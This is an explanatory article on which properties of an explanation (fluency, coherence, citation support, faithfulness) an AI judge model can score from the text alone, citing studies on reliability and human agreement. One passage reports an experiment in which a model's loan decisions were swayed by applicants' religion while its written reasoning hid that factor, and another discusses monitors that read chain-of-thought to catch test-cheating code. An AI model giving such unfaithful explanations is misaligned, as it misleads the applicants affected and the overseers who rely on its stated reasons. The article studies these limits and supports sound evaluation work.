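# Which properties of an explanation a judge model can score and which it cannot

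## Explanation properties, judge models and what a judge can see

A judge model is a large language model that scores text, usually text that another language model wrote. Companies and researchers use judge models to compare AI systems, pick the best of several drafts, label data and guide the training of new models. People used to do all of this work and still do some of it, but they are slower and cost more.

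The text a judge model reviews is very often an explanation, a passage that gives the reasons why an answer or decision is right, or why a person or model reached it. An explanation can be clear and well organised but rest on a false claim, or contain only true claims but omit the actual reason for the decision. These qualities need to be judged separately, and a judge model can assess some much better than others. This is partly because judges are more skilled at some assessments, though their skill has improved quickly, and partly because the text doesn't always contain the information needed.

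### How a judge model works

The simplest judge is an ordinary chat model with a set of instructions. According to *JudgeStealer* (2026), the prompt typically contains the user's question, one or more candidate responses, the marking criteria, and sometimes extra context such as a reference answer. The judge then generates its verdict as it would any other reply. If the prompt contains one response, the verdict is a score (pointwise scoring). If it contains two, the verdict is a choice between them, perhaps with the option of a tie (pairwise comparison), and if it contains several, the verdict can be a ranking (listwise). The judge may also add a few sentences of justification.

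The instructions can be very short. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) prints in full a pointwise prompt that has one line each for helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, then tells the judge to reply with only a whole number from 0 to 100. The accuracy line is "Is the information correct and well-reasoned?", and the prompt includes nothing to help the judge check this.

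A single score that combines four properties doesn't show which of them raised or lowered it. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 21 judge models to choose the better response overall in 50,013 pairs, and separately to compare the same pairs on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and level of detail. Each attribute question was asked twice, with the responses in swapped order, because some judges favour whichever text comes first. Two judges did this so strongly that they were left out of the main comparison. When two of the other 19 judges picked different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons where each judge's answer held in both orders. But judges weighted the attributes differently. Gemma-4-31B gave instruction-following more weight than correctness, and Gemma-3-27B gave empathy more weight than correctness. This variation is a good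 reason to consider the properties of an explanation one at a time.

A reward model also scores texts. Developers train it on texts that people or other models preferred, and it outputs a number, usually without written reasons. As *JudgeStealer* points out, its criteria come from that training data, whereas anyone can change a prompted judge's criteria by rewriting the prompt.

Developers can also add material to a judge's prompt. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) describes three common additions: a high-quality reference answer, a few examples with correct verdicts, and a rubric, which is a list of marking criteria, often weighted. Examples and rubrics mostly specify how to mark, while a reference answer adds information about the question itself. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) had 11 open models rate responses one at a time from 1 to 5.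 On average, the higher-rated response was the one people preferred 67.8% of the time without a reference answer and 73.6% of the time with one.

A judge is strictly *reference-free* when it gets only the question and the explanation. It has no reference answer, source document or search tool, and no access to the explainer, the model whose answer is being explained and which usually wrote the explanation. Some papers use the term more loosely, for any judge without a reference answer. Even a strictly reference-free judge still has what it learned in training, including arithmetic, a good deal of law and the titles of many real reports.

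### One explanation, property by property

Suppose a bank uses a language model to decide on loan applications and to write to the applicants. One letter reads:

> We cannot offer you this loan. Your debt is 48% of your income, above the 43% limit in the Harwick Report on Household Credit.

Nobody could establish the following facts just by reading this letter. The applicant's debts do come to 48% of income. The model made up the Harwick Report. It refused the loan because of the applicant's postcode, and the debt had nothing to do with it. The model approves the same application if only the postcode is changed, but still refuses it if only the debt is halved.

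*Fluency* is how well formed and readable the sentences are, and the letter has it. Researchers have defined even this simple property in different ways. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes how the definition varied when researchers tested judges on SummEval, a popular set of summaries with human ratings. The original raters used a five-point scale to rate whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical. One later team gave its judge a three-point scale and a broader definition that included spelling, punctuation and word choice, while another gave no definition.

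*Coherence* is how well the parts of a text fit together. The letter's second sentence gives the reason for the first, and both figures measure the same thing, so the letter passes again. *Step validity* is a narrower property, which is whether each step of an explanation follows from what precedes it. If the limit is 43% and the debt is 48%, the debt is over the limit, and a lender that applies the limit will refuse. That step would be just as valid if both numbers were false. If the letter said 38% instead of 48%, it would be just as fluent, but the refusal would no longer follow.

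*Completeness*, which some papers call coverage, is whether an explanation contains everything it needs. What it needs depends on who sets the standard. The letter is incomplete if the bank's rules require the bank to tell refused applicants how to appeal, but it is probably fine if the only requirement is a ground for refusal. The letter itself doesn't show which standard applies.

*Factual correctness* is whether an explanation's claims about the world are true. The letter's 48% figure is correct, and its 43% limit might be too, since the bank could have such a limit in its own handbook. The claim that the limit comes from the Harwick Report is false. *Citation support* is whether a cited source exists and contains what the explanation cites it for, and the letter fails on this property. The two properties need separate names because the claim about the limit could be true even though its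 citation doesn't support it.

*Faithfulness* is whether the explanation describes what led the explainer to its answer. The letter is unfaithful because it leaves out the postcode. Replacing the invented report with a real handbook would make every claim in the letter true but would not fix that omission.

*Source consistency* is whether a text agrees with a document in the judge's prompt. A judge given the application form could confirm the 48%. Papers on summarisation often call this "faithfulness" too, which is confusing because the letter could match the application form perfectly and still misreport the model's reasons. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to a reader, whether or not it is true or faithful.

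### Plausibility and faithfulness

The usual starting point for the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations is an opinion piece by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, which criticized researchers for conflating the two. Their simplest example is a system with an extra component that learned to write explanations by imitating human ones. This training makes the explanations sound right, but nothing in it ties them to what the system computed. Jacovi and Goldberg thought the confusion was dangerous. They described a court where a human judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the software's real reasoning. They suggested that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that setting.

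They concluded from this that a test of faithfulness must not use human ratings of quality. People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because they would have to understand the model already, and then they wouldn't need the explanation. Their ratings measure plausibility instead. Comparing the explanation with a human-written answer key has the same flaw.

An explanation's usefulness is also weak evidence that it describes how the system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting parts of the input. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People would find the sensible-looking highlights more convincing and so would do better at their task, even though the highlights have no connection with how the system reached its answers. The argument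 is about human readers, but it also applies to a reference-free judge model, which sees the same text and cannot see how the system works either.

Later papers have kept this vocabulary. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, applied it to the explanations that language models write about their own answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes both definitions from the 2020 paper. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, add that plausibility depends on the reader. For example, a layperson may accept a diagnosis full of technical terms even though a doctor would spot the flaw in it. They also note that a faithful explanation can accompany a wrong answer, as when a model accurately describes its own bad reasoning.

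Jacovi and Goldberg argued in 2020 that faithfulness comes in degrees, a point that later work tends to leave out. They reasoned that every explanation simplifies, so a strict yes-or-no standard would fail practically all of them. If the bank's model had weighed both debt and postcode, the letter would be partly faithful. The arithmetic below treats faithfulness as yes or no for convenience.

The bank is imaginary, but an experiment has produced something very close to its letter. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4 acted as a loan officer. Two of the applications had identical finances and differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. The model rejected one and approved the other. Its written reasoning relied on the same debt-to-income ratio both times, treating it as insurmountable in the rejection and as outweighed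 by good credit in the approval. Neither text gave religion as a reason, and each reads like ordinary credit reasoning on its own.

### What settles each property

The properties differ in what a judge would need to have in hand to decide them.

| Property | What settles it | The loan letter |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | The text | Passes |
| Coherence | The text | Passes |
| Step validity | The text | Passes |
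| Completeness | The text plus a standard of what is needed | Depends on the standard |
| Factual correctness | The world | Mixed |
| Citation support | The world, in particular the cited source | Fails |
| Faithfulness | The explainer's behaviour | Fails |

For fluency, coherence and step validity, a reference-free judge has the whole of the evidence. It may still get them wrong, but for want of skill and not for want of a document. (Step validity needs a small qualification. Steps in a specialised field lean on background that nobody writes down, such as a standard theorem, and the judge has to know it.)

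"The world" includes both public facts and private records. Whether the Harwick Report exists is a public fact, which a judge model may have learned in training. Whether this applicant's debts come to 48% of income is recorded in the bank's files. Two applicants could receive identical letters, with the figure correct for one and a clerical error for the other, and general knowledge would not help tell the two cases apart. The same distinction applies to completeness. A judge might have learned what a consumer-protection statute requires of a refusal letter, because the statute is public, but a bank's internal checklist is private.

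### The information limit

We can make that division exact. Let *x* be everything the judge receives, which in the reference-free case is its instructions, the question and the explanation. Let *F* be a hidden yes/no property, such as whether the explanation is faithful. A deterministic judge always gives the same *x* the same verdict, so if two cases share the same *x* but *F* holds in only one, the judge must be wrong about one of them. Some judges give different verdicts on different runs, but this randomness is unrelated to *F*, so it doesn't help them tell the two cases apart.

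How often could the best possible judge be right? Take one particular *x* and gather all the cases that produce it. *F* holds in some share of them, P(F|x). A judge that answers "yes" on this *x* is right in exactly that share of cases, and a judge that answers "no" is right in the rest, 1 − P(F|x). The best it can do is give whichever answer is right more often. Mixing the answers doesn't beat this: saying "yes" with probability *q* gives an accuracy of q·P(F|x) + (1 − q)·(1 − P(F|x)), which is an average of the two shares and can't exceed the larger one. Now average over all the texts the judge meets, in proportion to how often they occur:

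best possible accuracy = E[max(P(F|x), 1 − P(F|x))]

The accuracy above is one minus the Bayes error, E[min(P(F|x), 1 − P(F|x))], which is the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, credit this expression for the Bayes error to a 1968 paper by Cover.

Suppose the bank sends out 100 refusal letters with identical wording, and 30 of them are unfaithful. P(F|x) is 0.7 for every letter, so a judge is most accurate if it always answers "faithful". It is then right 70% of the time but catches none of the 30 unfaithful letters. A judge that always answers "unfaithful" catches all 30 and wrongly flags the other 70. One that flags 30 letters at random will, on average, catch 9 and wrongly flag 21, which lowers its accuracy to 58%. Whichever letters a judge flags,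 about 30% of them should be unfaithful, as in the whole batch. The judge could correctly report that each letter has a 70% chance of being faithful, but that would not help anyone find the 30 unfaithful ones.

Real explanations vary in wording, and sometimes the wording correlates with the hidden property. Suppose 40 of the 100 letters cite an outside report and 60 cite the bank's handbook, and suppose 24 of the 40 are unfaithful but only 6 of the 60. A judge that calls every report-citing letter unfaithful and every other letter faithful will be right about 24 + 54 = 78 of them, and it will catch 24 of the 30 unfaithful ones. So a judge can beat the 70% baseline on faithfulness without any information about how the model decided. But it also mislabels 16 faithful letters as unfaithful, because it has no way to distinguish them from the 24 that are.

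Weaker correlations may not change the judge's accuracy. If 50 letters cite a report and 50 cite the handbook, and 20 of the first group and 10 of the second are unfaithful, "faithful" is still the better guess for both groups and accuracy stays at 70%. The judge's ranking does improve a little. If it scores handbook letters higher, it will rank a random faithful letter above a random unfaithful one about 62% of the time, counting ties as half. A judge can therefore beat chance on one measure but not on another.

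Any such clue helps the judge only while the explainer keeps the habit behind it. If the explainer starts citing the handbook in every letter, the citations no longer help the judge. Training an explainer to score well with a judge can cause this.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, prove a related result about monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, to predict something about the output, such as whether code cheats on its tests. They compare the best possible reader of the prompt and the reasoning with the best reader of the prompt alone. Access to the reasoning never lowers the ideal reader's accuracy and raises it by at most √(2*I*), so no reader gains anything if *I* is zero. Here *I* is the conditional mutual information, which measures how far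 the reasoning narrows down the thing to be predicted once the prompt is known.

The text limits how well even an ideal monitor can do. A real monitor does worse, and Anwar and colleagues bound the shortfall using two errors that the monitor makes. The first is an error in modelling how the writer gets from reasoning to output. They call this the "information gap", although the text isn't missing any information. The second is an error in assessing the property itself, which more capacity or computing time can reduce.

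### Knowledge limits

A judge that doesn't know whether the Harwick Report exists has a different problem. The answer is the same for every letter that cites the report, so identical texts are either all true or all false on this point. P(F|x) is therefore either 0 or 1, and the best possible accuracy under the formula is 100%. A judge that gets it wrong has a *knowledge limit*, and a better-informed judge can do better.

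The limits set by a judge's knowledge can change quickly. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) took hard questions with known answers in academic subjects, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and had a single model answer each one several times. They then asked judges to choose between a correct response and an incorrect one. Each pair was shown in both orders, and a judge had to prefer the correct response in both, or prefer it in one and call a tie in the other. GPT-4o scored 56.6% on the main set, whose responses it had written itself, and 53.9% on 270 pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (September 2026) reported a score of 94.7% for GPT-6 on the same 270 pairs. The two papers may have scored inconsistent verdicts differently, but that would hardly account for a gap of 40 points.

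Improvement on that scale was possible because the right answer to a maths problem follows from the problem, so *x* contained everything needed by a judge with enough knowledge and reasoning ability to use it. Tan and colleagues also had the models solve the questions themselves. Overall, the models' accuracy as solvers was usually close to their accuracy as judges (54.6% and 56.6% for GPT-4o), which is about what one would expect if ability limited the judges' accuracy.

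With the 100 identical letters, GPT-6 would get the same *x* as GPT-4o and have the same ceiling of 70%. Only changing *x* would raise that ceiling. The bank could add the application form to the prompt so the judge could check the 48%. For the judge to score faithfulness, the bank would have to supply evidence about the model's behaviour, such as its decisions on copies of the application with the postcode changed. Either way, the judge would no longer be reference-free. When the limit is the judge's knowledge, using a stronger judge helps, as does adding a search tool or a reference answer.

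### Three ways to test a judge

The most common test of a judge model is agreement with human raters. People and the judge score the same texts, and the researcher computes how closely their scores match. Chehbouni and colleagues observe that early work on judge models relied mainly on this test. A good match shows that the judge can stand in for those raters, on those criteria, for that kind of text. This is close to what a test of fluency should show, since the purpose of fluency is to make text easy for people to read.

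The test inherits any faults in the ratings. Chehbouni and colleagues list vague instructions and missing definitions among the common faults, and cite evidence that correlations can be inflated when the human raters were unsure. They also separate *reliability*, which is getting the same score again on a repeat, from *validity*, which is measuring the intended thing. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, illustrates the difference. Its three judge models and three human annotators all ranked the three experimental settings in the same order, but on individual cases the judges agreed with one another more than with the human consensus.

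Agreement with human raters can be a poor target for a judge on difficult material. Tan and colleagues argue that crowd workers may favour the longer or more plausible answer over the correct one when questions are hard. If Jacovi and Goldberg are right, human ratings of faithfulness measure plausibility, so a judge that perfectly imitated sensible human readers would give the Harwick letter a good mark.

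Another approach is to plant a known fault in a sound text and see whether the judge notices it. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, put one defect into each of 120 clean solutions: 60 one-digit slips in an intermediate value and 60 misstatements of a rule, criterion or formula. The judge saw the altered step and, separately, the original step, and a catch counted only if the judge flagged the altered step and not the original. Without that condition, a judge that flagged everything would get a perfect score. In the loan letter, the equivalent would be to change 48% to 38%, or to swap a genuine source for an invented one.

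Because the tester planted the fault, its location is certain and a miss is easy to identify. But a judge's results on planted faults may not carry over to faults that arise naturally. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), on AI-written clinical notes, reports that the same judge scored 0.939 on errors constructed by researchers and 0.827 on errors curated by physicians. The test notes also had one planted error each, whereas a real note may have several. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which planted contradictions in scientific papers, likewise found that automated reviewers did worse on real mistakes.

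The planting can itself go wrong. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a case in which a shared length cap silently cut off the texts from one of the models that generated the test items. The standard robustness statistics couldn't reveal this, and someone found it by reading the raw items.

Unfaithfulness is hard to plant because editing an explanation's text doesn't change the decision behind it, so the tester has to alter the explainer. Arcuschin and colleagues did this to check their own method, which runs the model as well as reading its text. They put secret biases into the instructions of the model Gemma 3 27B, and the method found 85% of them.

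The remaining option is to establish the outcome by some means that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the text. For factual claims that can mean using an answer key, and for citations it means looking up the source. The check has to be able to refute the explanation, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* states. JudgeBench is a test of this type. However, an answer key establishes only that the final answer is right, and a response can reach a right answer through a bad step.

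Checking faithfulness against an independent outcome means running the explainer again, as in the religion experiment. Arcuschin and colleagues used a counterfactual test, which changes one feature to see whether the decision changes. They prepared two versions of each application, one with the feature made prominent and one with it removed, and recorded the model's decision on each. If the feature had no influence, changes from refusal to approval should be about as common as changes from approval to refusal. This was not the case for religion with Claude Sonnet 4, which approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often over 2,500 applications.

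A second language model then read the reasoning in the cases that had flipped, to check whether it cited religion as a ground for the decision. The reasoning did so in only 12.4% of them. A judge model is suited to this check because the text contains all the evidence needed. When Arcuschin and colleagues compared their model's answers with human labels, it was right 84% of the time. The reruns were still needed to show whether religion had affected the decision, because reading the reasoning could not establish that.

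Counterfactual tests cover only the features that someone thought to vary, and an edit may change more than intended. A quality check in the same study rejected 42% of the candidate features for this kind of reason. The result also describes a tendency over thousands of applications, which is weaker than a finding about any single letter. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that language models can change their answer over a missing comma, or between two runs on the same input, so one changed answer proves little.

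The information limit also applies here, with a larger *x*. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of it for detectors that work from a model's responses to such interventions. No detector that uses only those responses can distinguish a model that uses its stated reasoning from one that does not if the two respond identically to every intervention in the test.

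## Scoring fluency and coherence

Fluency and coherence should be the easiest properties for a reference-free judge to score, because all the evidence is in the text. Language models have also learned from an enormous amount of good and bad writing, so they should have the skill to judge it.

The text doesn't show how strictly human raters will score it, though. Researchers usually measure fluency and coherence by asking readers to score a text from 1 to 5, and two careful readers can notice the same clumsy sentence but give the text different scores, one a 4 and the other a 3. A judge can therefore disagree with human raters by putting the texts in the wrong order, or by putting them in the right order but scoring them all too high or too low.

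### Agreement with human raters

SummEval, the set of rated summaries mentioned earlier, allows a comparison by criterion. It has 1,600 summaries that 16 systems wrote from 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowd workers scored each summary. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had two open models of about 27 billion parameters, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, score the same summaries on the same four criteria. The judges saw the news article along with the summary for every criterion except fluency, for which they saw only the summary.

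Krippendorff's α measures agreement as one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to that expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative when two sets of scores disagree more than expected by chance. The table gives the α between each source's scores and the median expert score. The last column gives a realistic ceiling, calculated by comparing each expert with the median of the other two and averaging the results.

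| Criterion | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 | Crowd workers | One expert against the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Source consistency | 0.65 | 0.55 | −0.35 | 0.75 |
| Relevance (keeps the important content) | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Fluency | −0.38 | −0.19 | −0.39 | 0.57 |

On coherence, both judges agreed with the experts almost as well as the experts agreed with each other, and far better than the crowd workers did. We would expect this of a property that can be judged from the text alone. The result slightly overstates how well the judges score coherence, because the coherence prompt also told the judge to check that the summary covered the article's main points. SummEval's summaries also come from old systems that make more surface errors than current models do, which gives a judge more to notice.

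The judges agreed poorly with the experts on fluency, mostly because of where they placed their scores on the scale. The median expert score was 5 on 86% of the summaries, so a judge that always answered 5 would have matched the experts equally often. Gemma 3 matched them on only 13% of the summaries and Qwen 3.5 on 25%, and when either model missed, its score was usually too low.

Harshness alone can make α negative. Suppose experts give 86 of 100 summaries a 5 and the other 14 a 4, and a judge scores every summary exactly one point lower. The judge has ranked the summaries perfectly, but α is about −0.48 because the judge and the experts never give a summary the same score. The real judges' rankings were far from perfect. Kendall's τ, which compares only the order, was 0.25 for Gemma 3 and 0.30 for Qwen 3.5 on fluency, and 0.43 and 0.42 on coherence.

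The judges may have been harsh because they followed their instructions. SummEval's summaries are entirely in lower case, but its definition of fluency rules out capitalisation errors. Haldar and colleagues also added a rubric requiring no formatting problems, which they think may have contributed. The experts used the same definition but evidently didn't lower their scores for missing capitals.

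They then trained a simple statistical model to predict the experts' ratings from each judge's internal activity just before it gave its score. On 320 summaries held out from training, the predictions for fluency had an α of 0.56 with Gemma 3 and 0.60 with Qwen 3.5, about as good as an expert. This comparison favours the predictor, because it learned the experts' scale from their ratings and the judges were given none. But a similar predictor fitted to the judge's own output improved on the raw score and still did worse than the one that used the internal activity. So the judges' internal activity contained more information about the quality of the sentences than their scores did. The text had all the information needed to rate fluency, and a better prompt or some calibration could plausibly recover part of what the scores lost.

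Fewer studies compare judge models with people on explanations than on news summaries. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings from GPT-4o and a small Mistral model with those from 38 people. The explanations were for a classifier that sorted iris flowers into two species. One kind listed the influential measurements, and the other showed similar flowers. Average ratings for understandability didn't differ significantly between people and either judge. For satisfaction, completeness, usefulness and trust, at least one judge differed from people on each kind of explanation. These results fit the idea that judge models can score the qualities they can read from the text, but the evidence is thin because the study used only six flowers and similar averages don't show that people and judges preferred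 the same explanations.

### Consistency from one scoring to the next

A judge model that scores the same text inconsistently can't agree reliably with other raters. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, measured self-consistency with item response theory, which exam designers use to separate a candidate's ability from a question's difficulty. In this study, the text takes the place of the candidate, and the wording of the judge's prompt takes the place of the question.

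Each text has a hidden quality θ. The probability that the judge gives it a score of *k* or higher is

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b_k)))

The threshold b_k is the quality at which the judge is as likely as not to award at least *k*, and *a* is how sharply the judge separates texts on either side of that threshold. Choi and colleagues ran every judge with four versions of its prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. Each version had its own *a* and thresholds, but a text's quality stayed the same across all four. The reliability of the judge is then

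ρ = (variance of the estimated qualities) / (that variance + average uncertainty in each estimate)

A ρ of 0.7 means that 70% of the variation comes from differences between the texts and 30% from measurement error. By convention, 0.7 is the lowest acceptable value.

The seven judges included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two Llama 4 models. Their reliability in scoring coherence ranged from 0.84 to 0.94 on SummEval and from 0.79 to 0.86 on TopicalChat, a set of conversational replies. On HelpSteer-2, a set of chatbot responses, it ranged from 0.40 to 0.68, below the conventional minimum for every judge. Their reliability in scoring the complexity of the same responses was 0.77 to 0.89, which suggests the difficulty was specific to coherence.

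The formula suggests a likely reason. If nearly all the texts are about equally coherent, the variance of the estimated qualities shrinks while the uncertainty stays the same, so ρ falls even if the judge is as capable as before. Modern chatbots rarely write incoherent prose, and the explanations people now ask judges to score are more like chatbot responses than like SummEval's old summaries. A judge could be good at recognising an incoherent explanation and still be poor at ranking a batch of coherent ones.

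The marking scale also affects reliability. TopicalChat's coherence scale has three points. When Choi and colleagues replaced it with a five-point scale, reliability rose to between 0.90 and 0.95. A seven-point scale did not consistently raise it further.

Repeated scoring gives a more direct check. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) fixed the hypotheses and analysis in advance and had 12 judge models mark student essays at least three times each. The main set was 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, marked out of 1,000. Nine judges reached a dependability of 0.80 (where 1 is perfectly repeatable) from a single marking, and the other three needed two.

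Repeatable scores can still be wrong. Compared with the human marks, Llama 3.3 70B was 30 points too generous on average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 189 points too harsh. Correlation with the human marks, the usual statistic, did not reveal this difference, since it was between 0.47 and 0.56 for every judge. Averaging several markings from one judge removes random variation but not the judge's harshness. Sunkavalli also used four sets of English essays that two trained people had each marked. On three of the sets, even the best judge's typical error was larger than the typical difference between the two people.

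Calibration removed only part of the judges' error. Sunkavalli used 100 human-marked essays to estimate each judge's average offset from the human marks, and subtracting that offset reduced the typical error on other essays from 191 points to 160. The remaining error came from disagreement about particular essays. A new version of a model can also make an old calibration inaccurate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 had.

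### Explanations from compressed models

Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, tested judges on explanations that models had written about their own answers. They wanted to know whether quantisation, which shrinks a model by storing its numerical weights less precisely, makes its explanations worse. They used 12 versions of Qwen2.5, covering three sizes, each at full precision and in three quantised forms. Each version decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. It then explained its answer both in ordinary prose and with a counterfactual example, which is a lightly edited input meant to change the model's answer.

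Forty-eight native English speakers each rated 15 explanations for coherence and trustworthiness on a scale from 1 to 5. Three judge models, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 3 27B, rated the same sample.

The judges' coherence scores for the prose explanations largely agreed. DeepSeek-R1's average scores for the 12 versions correlated at 0.82 with GPT-OSS's and 0.69 with Gemma's. DeepSeek-R1's and GPT-OSS's trustworthiness scores also agreed (0.86), but Gemma's were unrelated to either. Gemma's trustworthiness averages all lay between 3.47 and 3.80, so there was hardly any variation to correlate. But DeepSeek-R1's and GPT-OSS's scores for the counterfactual examples were essentially uncorrelated on both properties.

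None of the judges' scores correlated significantly with the human ratings. For the coherence of prose explanations, GPT-OSS had the highest correlation, at 0.498 (p = 0.10). Wang and colleagues conclude that, in their setting, judge models can't replace people.

That null result is weak evidence. Although 48 people took part, the correlation is calculated from only 12 pairs of averages, one pair for each version of the model. With so few points, a correlation of 0.498 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.11 to 0.83, which is consistent with both a useless judge and a very good one. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of this size would produce a significant result less than 40% of the time. The estimate also depends heavily on one version, a quantised 32-billion-parameter model whose explanations people, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-R1 all scored lowest for coherence. Without it, GPT-OSS's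 correlation with people drops to about 0.17.

The judge models differed from people more clearly in how high they scored the explanations than in how they ranked them. People's average coherence ratings for the prose explanations ranged from 2.47 to 3.71, while DeepSeek-R1's ranged from 4.07 to 5.00. These judges gave higher scores than people did, but the models that judged fluency in SummEval and nearly all the essay judges gave lower ones, so no single correction would suit every task.

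The definition of coherence may have added to the disagreement. It covered whether the explanation was sensible and clear, and also whether it "effectively captures the rationale". A rater who took the last part literally would need to know why the model gave its answer, which can't be determined from the text alone.

### Whether judges keep criteria apart

A coherence score is useful as a measure of coherence only if it doesn't reflect a general impression of the text instead. In the halo effect, a rater's impression of one property raises or lowers the scores they give to others. A judge model would show this effect if it marked an explanation as complete because it reads smoothly.

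Haldar and colleagues checked whether raters distinguish between criteria by treating a rater's scores on two criteria as if they came from two different raters, and computing α between them. If a rater gives every summary the same score for coherence as for fluency, α is 1. The crowd workers came closest to this, with an α between 0.36 and 0.57 for every pair of criteria and an average of 0.45, so they were giving something like one overall mark for all four criteria. The experts averaged 0.05, Gemma 3 averaged 0.10 and Qwen 3.5 averaged 0.06.

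These averages mix positive and negative values that partly cancel. The averages of the absolute values are 0.27 for the experts, 0.34 for Gemma 3 and 0.21 for Qwen 3.5. The experts still fall between the two judges, and both judges are still below the crowd. By this measure, the judges separate the four criteria about as sharply as the experts do.

But the judge models' scores group differently from the experts'. The experts' scores for coherence and relevance tended to go together (0.52), as did their scores for source consistency and fluency (0.43). Gemma 3's strongest link was between coherence and fluency (0.53), which were not linked in the experts' scores (−0.17). Its scores for source consistency and fluency tended to move in opposite directions (−0.42), unlike the experts'. Qwen 3.5 separated source consistency from the other three properties. A judge's four scores can therefore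 be distinct from one another without measuring quite the same properties as the experts' scores.

Neither a low nor a high value of α is enough to determine whether there is halo. Good writers tend to be good at several things, so even an honest rater's scores will rise and fall together to some extent. To account for this, Sunkavalli first estimated the score each essay should get on each criterion, given the essay's overall quality, the rater's harshness and the criterion's difficulty. The halo measure is the average correlation between criteria in how far the actual scores differ from these estimates. A positive correlation between grammar and argument, for example, means that essays scoring higher than expected for grammar also tend to score higher than expected for argument.

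The judges' average halo was 0.26 on the Brazilian essays. The planned comparison was with trained human raters, who averaged 0.15 on two sets of the English essays. The judges looked worse than people, but the two groups had marked different essays, in different languages, on different criteria. Sunkavalli therefore collected another 7,700 scores from the judges on the two English sets, using the human raters' criteria, and analysed people and judges together.

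This reversed the result. No judge showed a larger halo than the more halo-prone human rater on either set. The judges' halo ranged from 0.07 to 0.36 on one set, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On the other set, it ranged from 0.27 to 0.58, compared with 0.53 and 0.59 for the human raters.

Sunkavalli added this check after seeing the first result, and regards the question as unresolved until someone repeats the comparison with a plan fixed in advance. The halo measure is also unstable. The same human raters had halo scores between 0.00 and 0.26 when analysed on their own and between 0.36 and 0.59 when analysed alongside the judges, so figures from different studies are not comparable. The evidence indicates that judges show halo, but nobody has shown that they have more of it than trained people.

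The two studies also collected scores differently. Haldar and colleagues used a separate prompt for each criterion, without the judge's other scores in it, while the essay judges gave all five scores in one reply. Sunkavalli tested whether this matters by having six cheaper judges mark each criterion in a separate call. Their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. Anyone who wants separate scores for an explanation's coherence and completeness would do well to request each in its own call.

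### Whether readable explanations help their users

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a high readability score is a sign that an explanation is useful. Its five experiments included 2,730 judgments. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, stood in for non-expert users, and no humans took part.

The experiments used a program that forecasts a household's weekly electricity use. SHAP, a standard method, calculates how much each input, such as the previous week's consumption, pushed a forecast up or down. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned those figures into short written explanations for 60 test weeks. In an earlier study of the same set-up, GPT-4o's explanations had averaged 4.29 out of 5 and DeepSeek-R1's 4.66 for qualities such as plausibility, coherence and comprehensibility. These high ratings therefore apply to this way of producing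 explanations, and the new experiments measured only how the explanations affected their users.

In every experiment, users saw the underlying data with or without an explanation, then answered a question and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In the fourth experiment, only the worked examples came with explanations.

| Task | Correct without explanations | Correct with explanations |
|---|---|---|
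| Estimate how far off the forecast was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same, with mismatched explanations as a control | 45.0% | 47.9% (mismatched: 45.8%) |
| Predict how the forecast would change if an input changed | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five worked examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise forecasts based on corrupted data as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the differences in the first four rows is statistically significant, but the intervals are too wide to prove that the explanations were useless. In the fourth experiment, the explanations could have multiplied the odds of a correct answer by anything from 0.75 to 4.61. The differences are also about as large as the noise. Users without explanations had the same task and the same kinds of information in the first two experiments, yet their accuracy differed by more than three percentage points between the two.

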